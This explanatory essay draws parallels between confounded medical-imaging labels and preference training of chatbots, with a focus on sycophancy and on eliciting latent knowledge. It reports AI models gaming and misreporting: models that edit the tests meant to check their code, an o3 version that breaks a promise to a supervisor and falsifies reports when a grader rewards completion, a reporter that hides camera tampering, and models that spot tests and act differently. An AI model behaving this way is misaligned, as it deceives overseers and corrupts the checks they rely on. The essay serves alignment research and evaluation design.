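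A hospital can get cleaner labels by asking radiologists to read a random sample of images and record their findings before they see the model's output. It can also run a new version for a while without showing clinicians its output, as the Boston sepsis study did. CT scans and biopsies provide a more independent answer, but only if the model's score doesn't determine who gets them. All of this takes staff time, and hiding a useful score could delay someone's care. Showing the score immediately after the first reading avoids most of that delay, but the label still reflects the referring doctor's suspicion because the radiologist has read the imaging request.

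## What carries over to AI systems trained on human judgments

Developers train chatbots partly on judgments by people or other models about which replies are better. Like a radiology report, such a judgment records what the evaluator believed, so a system can score well by predicting that belief instead of the truth.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers next fine-tune it on requests paired with good replies. Preference training then teaches it which of two replies is better.

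Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two replies to the same request and choose one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores account for the raters' choices, usually by this rule:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

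When the reward model gives two replies equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model. The preferences may come from a language model acting as judge, or from an assumption that a strong model's reply is better than a weak model's. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as tests run on the code.

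A rater's choice doesn't record her reason for it. She may have picked a reply because it was correct or because it agreed with what she already believed. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

### A reporter that predicts what people would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. But the forecast also looks good for a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

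To forecast the video correctly, the predictor's internal calculations must in some sense represent the tampering that will happen. Christiano and his co-authors therefore want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply the training answers only for situations they understand.

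Two different reporters would fit those answers. The *direct translator* expresses what the predictor has computed in human terms. The *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would give. They agree wherever people are right, so correct training answers fit both equally well. If some of the answers are mistaken, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistakes. It would also fail to report any tampering that fooled the people watching.

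A simpler version of the same choice arises when a model is trained on radiology reports. Radiologists tend to leave out findings unrelated to why the scan was ordered, so a model that predicted what the radiologist would write would match the labels better than one that detected every enlarged heart.

The thought experiment shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it does. Some encouraging evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity usually recovered the correct answer. The researchers had installed those errors deliberately, with an obvious trigger, so recovering the correct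 answer may be easier in these models than in one that absorbed its raters' mistakes throughout training.

### Matching the parts

| Medical imaging | Training on judgments |
|---|---|
| Doctor's suspicion before the diagnosis | Rater's belief before reading the replies |
| Ruler or portable tag | Agreement with the rater, or a confident tone |
| Radiologist's report | Rater's choice |
| Second hospital with the same habits | Second group of raters with the same blind spots |
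| Biopsy | A check that doesn't depend on the rater, such as running the program |

A rater's prior belief is most like a doctor's suspicion when the rater writes her own requests. Suppose she wrongly believes that a supplement cures colds, asks how much to take, and then prefers the reply that accepts her premise. Her belief has affected both the question and the label, much as a doctor's suspicion affects both the image and the report. If she were judging someone else's conversation, her belief could distort only the label.

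In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat preference data as observational data confounded by the rater's aims. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged responses to one set of requests for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness. The two sets differ because people testing for harm write more provocative requests. A reward model can therefore confuse what a rater values with the kind of request she writes.

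To test this, they used a version of the dataset with synthetic labels, so that every pair of replies had a judgment under both aims. They told each reward model which aim applied. When each aim always appeared with its usual kind of request in training, all three designs did well on new examples of the same combinations. On unfamiliar combinations, such as a provocative request judged for helpfulness, accuracy was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose as they added more of those combinations to the training data.

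Agreement and confidence may plausibly play the same role as the ruler. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also cite studies in which reward models relied on simpler cues, such as the length or formatting of a reply.

Hiring more raters corrects their individual mistakes but not a misconception they share. If a common misconception leaves each rater with a 40% chance of choosing the correct reply, the majority of 101 independent raters would choose correctly only about 2% of the time. A new group with the same misconception would confirm the result, just as testing a model at a second hospital can fail to expose a shortcut that depends on habits both hospitals share.

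### Is sycophancy in the preference data?

If raters reward agreement with their own beliefs, the replies they choose should agree with users more often than the ones they reject. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews earlier evidence of this pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer replies that matched their beliefs. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred replies in four datasets showed slightly more social sycophancy (flattering or excusing the user) than rejected ones.

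The paper then examines three datasets of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human preferences can therefore favour agreement in some cases without training a model to flatter users in every case. A preference for agreement is also weak evidence of bias when the user is right.

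In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined when sycophancy appears during training. They tested saved versions of three open models on three measures: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and social sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

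That is evidence that raters' choices don't cause most of the problem. Human judgment could still be a source, because people also wrote the original text and developers chose the example replies for fine-tuning. Anyone who examined only the preference data could miss much of the cause.

### A trait that passed through neutral-looking data

One of those three models, OLMo 3, shows a large increase on a different test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways. Some challenges bluntly told the model that it was wrong and should admit it. The version with 7 billion parameters switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

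Yang's team also pressed OLMo 3 to change correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, using four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Under this pressure the model already gave way 60.5% of the time before DPO, and the rate rose only to 63.8% after DPO. The two groups agree that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage. Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic, but the effect depends on the data and the test.

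The OLMo 3 preference data looks harmless and appears to teach the model to correct people. Fel and colleagues, who repeated part of the work at Goodfire, used a language model to label sycophantic replies. It flagged less than 1% of the data, and more of the flagged replies were rejected than chosen. Blank's team found that when only one of two replies endorsed a user's false claim, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time.

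The cause seems to be where the replies came from. For about half of the data, the developers took every chosen reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. On the switching test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. DPO trains a model on the difference between chosen and rejected replies, so the trained model apparently learned the large model's sycophancy along with its higher quality.

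To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on those pairs. The trained model switched to a wrong answer 35% of the time when the large model's replies were the chosen ones, and 0.6% of the time when the small model's were. They also trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of source models. The ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results (R² = 0.76).

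The sycophancy could not be traced to a small set of examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce it. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so most of the dataset could be removed without changing the result.

The experiment supports only part of the comparison with medicine. No human rater chose between those replies, so it doesn't show a model learning raters' beliefs. It is closer to the early COVID-19 datasets, because the label was supposed to represent quality but also identified the source. But researchers could see the side markers on the X-rays, whereas nobody has identified the feature of the text that carried the sycophancy.

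The experiments covered only one kind of sycophancy and only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from two families. Larger models may acquire sycophancy in other ways.

### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

Fel's team tried to stop the increase without changing the data, using the kind of penalty they had tested on chest drains. They took the direction from the average difference between OLMo 3's internal activity on sycophantic replies and on other replies, measured before DPO. During DPO, they penalised the model whenever its preference for the chosen reply depended on that direction.

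With the best version of the penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept most of its gains from DPO on six benchmarks. Filtering the data, adjusting the rewards for individual examples and adding special training prompts each reduced sycophancy only by giving up a similar share of the other gains, much as a lower learning rate would. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

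The model could still represent sycophancy internally. The original detector's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained detector separated sycophantic replies from others perfectly. This is useful for monitoring, because the penalty changed how the model used the information but left it detectable.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce a known fault when they can't find its source in the data. But they had to suspect sycophancy in advance and have examples of it. Several other versions of the penalty failed. The parts of the training data that most activated the sycophancy direction were mostly formatting and sentence boundaries, so the experiment doesn't explain how the trait got through.

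### Models that side with their grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, even when the developer wants something else. This *reward-seeking* looks the same as good behaviour as long as the grader and the developer want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Zech's pneumonia model, which could identify the hospital instead of the disease.

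Their test creates a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set showed AI models acting on the preferences it described.

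The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. Breaking the promise was the way to complete the task. They tested an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
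|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, involving falsified reports, showed a similar pattern. In the late version, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

A model that is honest more often under one set of documents isn't necessarily seeking reward, since any document that discusses honesty might encourage it. The researchers therefore also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, later versions of the model increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders and even fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

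As a further check, Højmark and colleagues applied the test to models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained in a setting where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests for their code. In a model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In a model based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

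The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training a model on invented documents may also change it in unintended ways, and the grader in those documents was a program rather than a person. The experiment therefore supports the broader worry that a model can come to follow its supervisor's standard over its developer's wishes, but it does not show that a model adopts human raters' mistaken beliefs.

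### Where the comparison fails

An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies that the grader scores, and training reinforces whatever scores well, so a slight preference in the grader can become a strong habit in the model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score), where β is how hard training pushes for a high score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

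Suppose that when a user makes a false claim, raters 55% of the time prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user. Under the scoring rule given earlier, agreement then scores only 0.2 points higher. If the model originally agreed with such claims 20% of the time, training raises that to 41% with β = 5 and to 65% with β = 10. A classifier trained to predict the raters' choices would just learn the 55% figure.

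If raters reliably preferred corrections, the same process would reduce sycophancy. The size of any increase also depends on how often the model agrees with false claims at the start. If that rate were only 1%, β = 5 would raise it to less than 3%.

Reinforcement learning can also undermine automatic checks, which are the equivalent of a biopsy. These checks are independent of human opinion only while the model can't tamper with them. A pneumothorax program can't alter the CT scan that doctors later use to check it, but Redwood's models learned to edit the tests that were supposed to check their code.

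Unlike an image classifier, a language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In trial versions of their experiment, Højmark's team saw models identify a stated grader preference as a trap and choose the developer's preference for that reason, so they taught the preferences through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

Some judgments can be checked independently, as when running a program shows whether it works. Many others have no equivalent of a biopsy, including whether advice about a family quarrel is wise. One test of social sycophancy that Yang and colleagues used compares a model's verdicts on personal disputes with those of a Reddit community, but that community is a second group of raters who may share blind spots with the first.

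The matching that exposed confounding in the Mount Sinai hip fracture model needed records of what doctors knew. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually contain the request, the replies and the choice, often with a time, but only sometimes a reliable identifier for the rater. These datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what the rater had read beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress might shift many raters' choices in the same direction, but they offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody can test it without such records.

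### What developers can do

The best-tested lesson is to evaluate models on cases where the supervisor and the truth disagree. Suppose raters are right about 90% of questions. A model that copies them perfectly will match all their labels, while a perfectly truthful model will match only 90% and look worse. On the questions the raters got wrong, the copier will always be wrong and the truthful model will always be right. The sycophancy test for OLMo 3 and the promise test for o3 both create such disagreements, and each revealed behaviour that ordinary scores could have missed, although researchers designed both tests around a fault they already suspected.

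Developers who use models to generate preference data should also check where the chosen and rejected replies come from. In OLMo 3, training on pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by another model increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Training on Tülu 3's original data slightly reduced sycophancy, but when Blank's team rebuilt the data with one strong and one weak source, sycophancy more than doubled. This evidence is experimental, but it comes only from small models.

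The evidence for recording what the supervisor knew is less direct. Before showing the replies, developers could ask raters to give their own answer and say how sure they are. They could then check whether a reward model is less accurate when the correct reply contradicts the rater's first answer. This is an inference from the hip fracture study, and none of the experiments described here tested it on preference data.

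Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) proposes using short written reasons in training so that a reward model can learn which feature of an agent's behaviour determined the choice. But a rater may not know what swayed her, and a doctor's note about why she ordered an X-ray may be wrong for the same reason. Records are also not enough by themselves, since the reward models trained on HH-RLHF were given each rater's aim and still failed until the training data included exceptions to the usual pattern.

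The argument for keeping some labels independent of the raters also comes mostly from medicine. A developer testing a programming assistant could plant a subtle bug, record where it is, and check whether the model reports the bug or repeats a reviewer's mistaken approval. She should keep some of these cases out of training, because they stop being an independent test once the model has learned from them.

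In a similar method that Christiano and colleagues consider for the vault, a trusted person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels what really happened. These labels would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could still pass by simulating a better-informed observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter would fail only on tampering that no person could have devised, and the method provides no labels for those cases.
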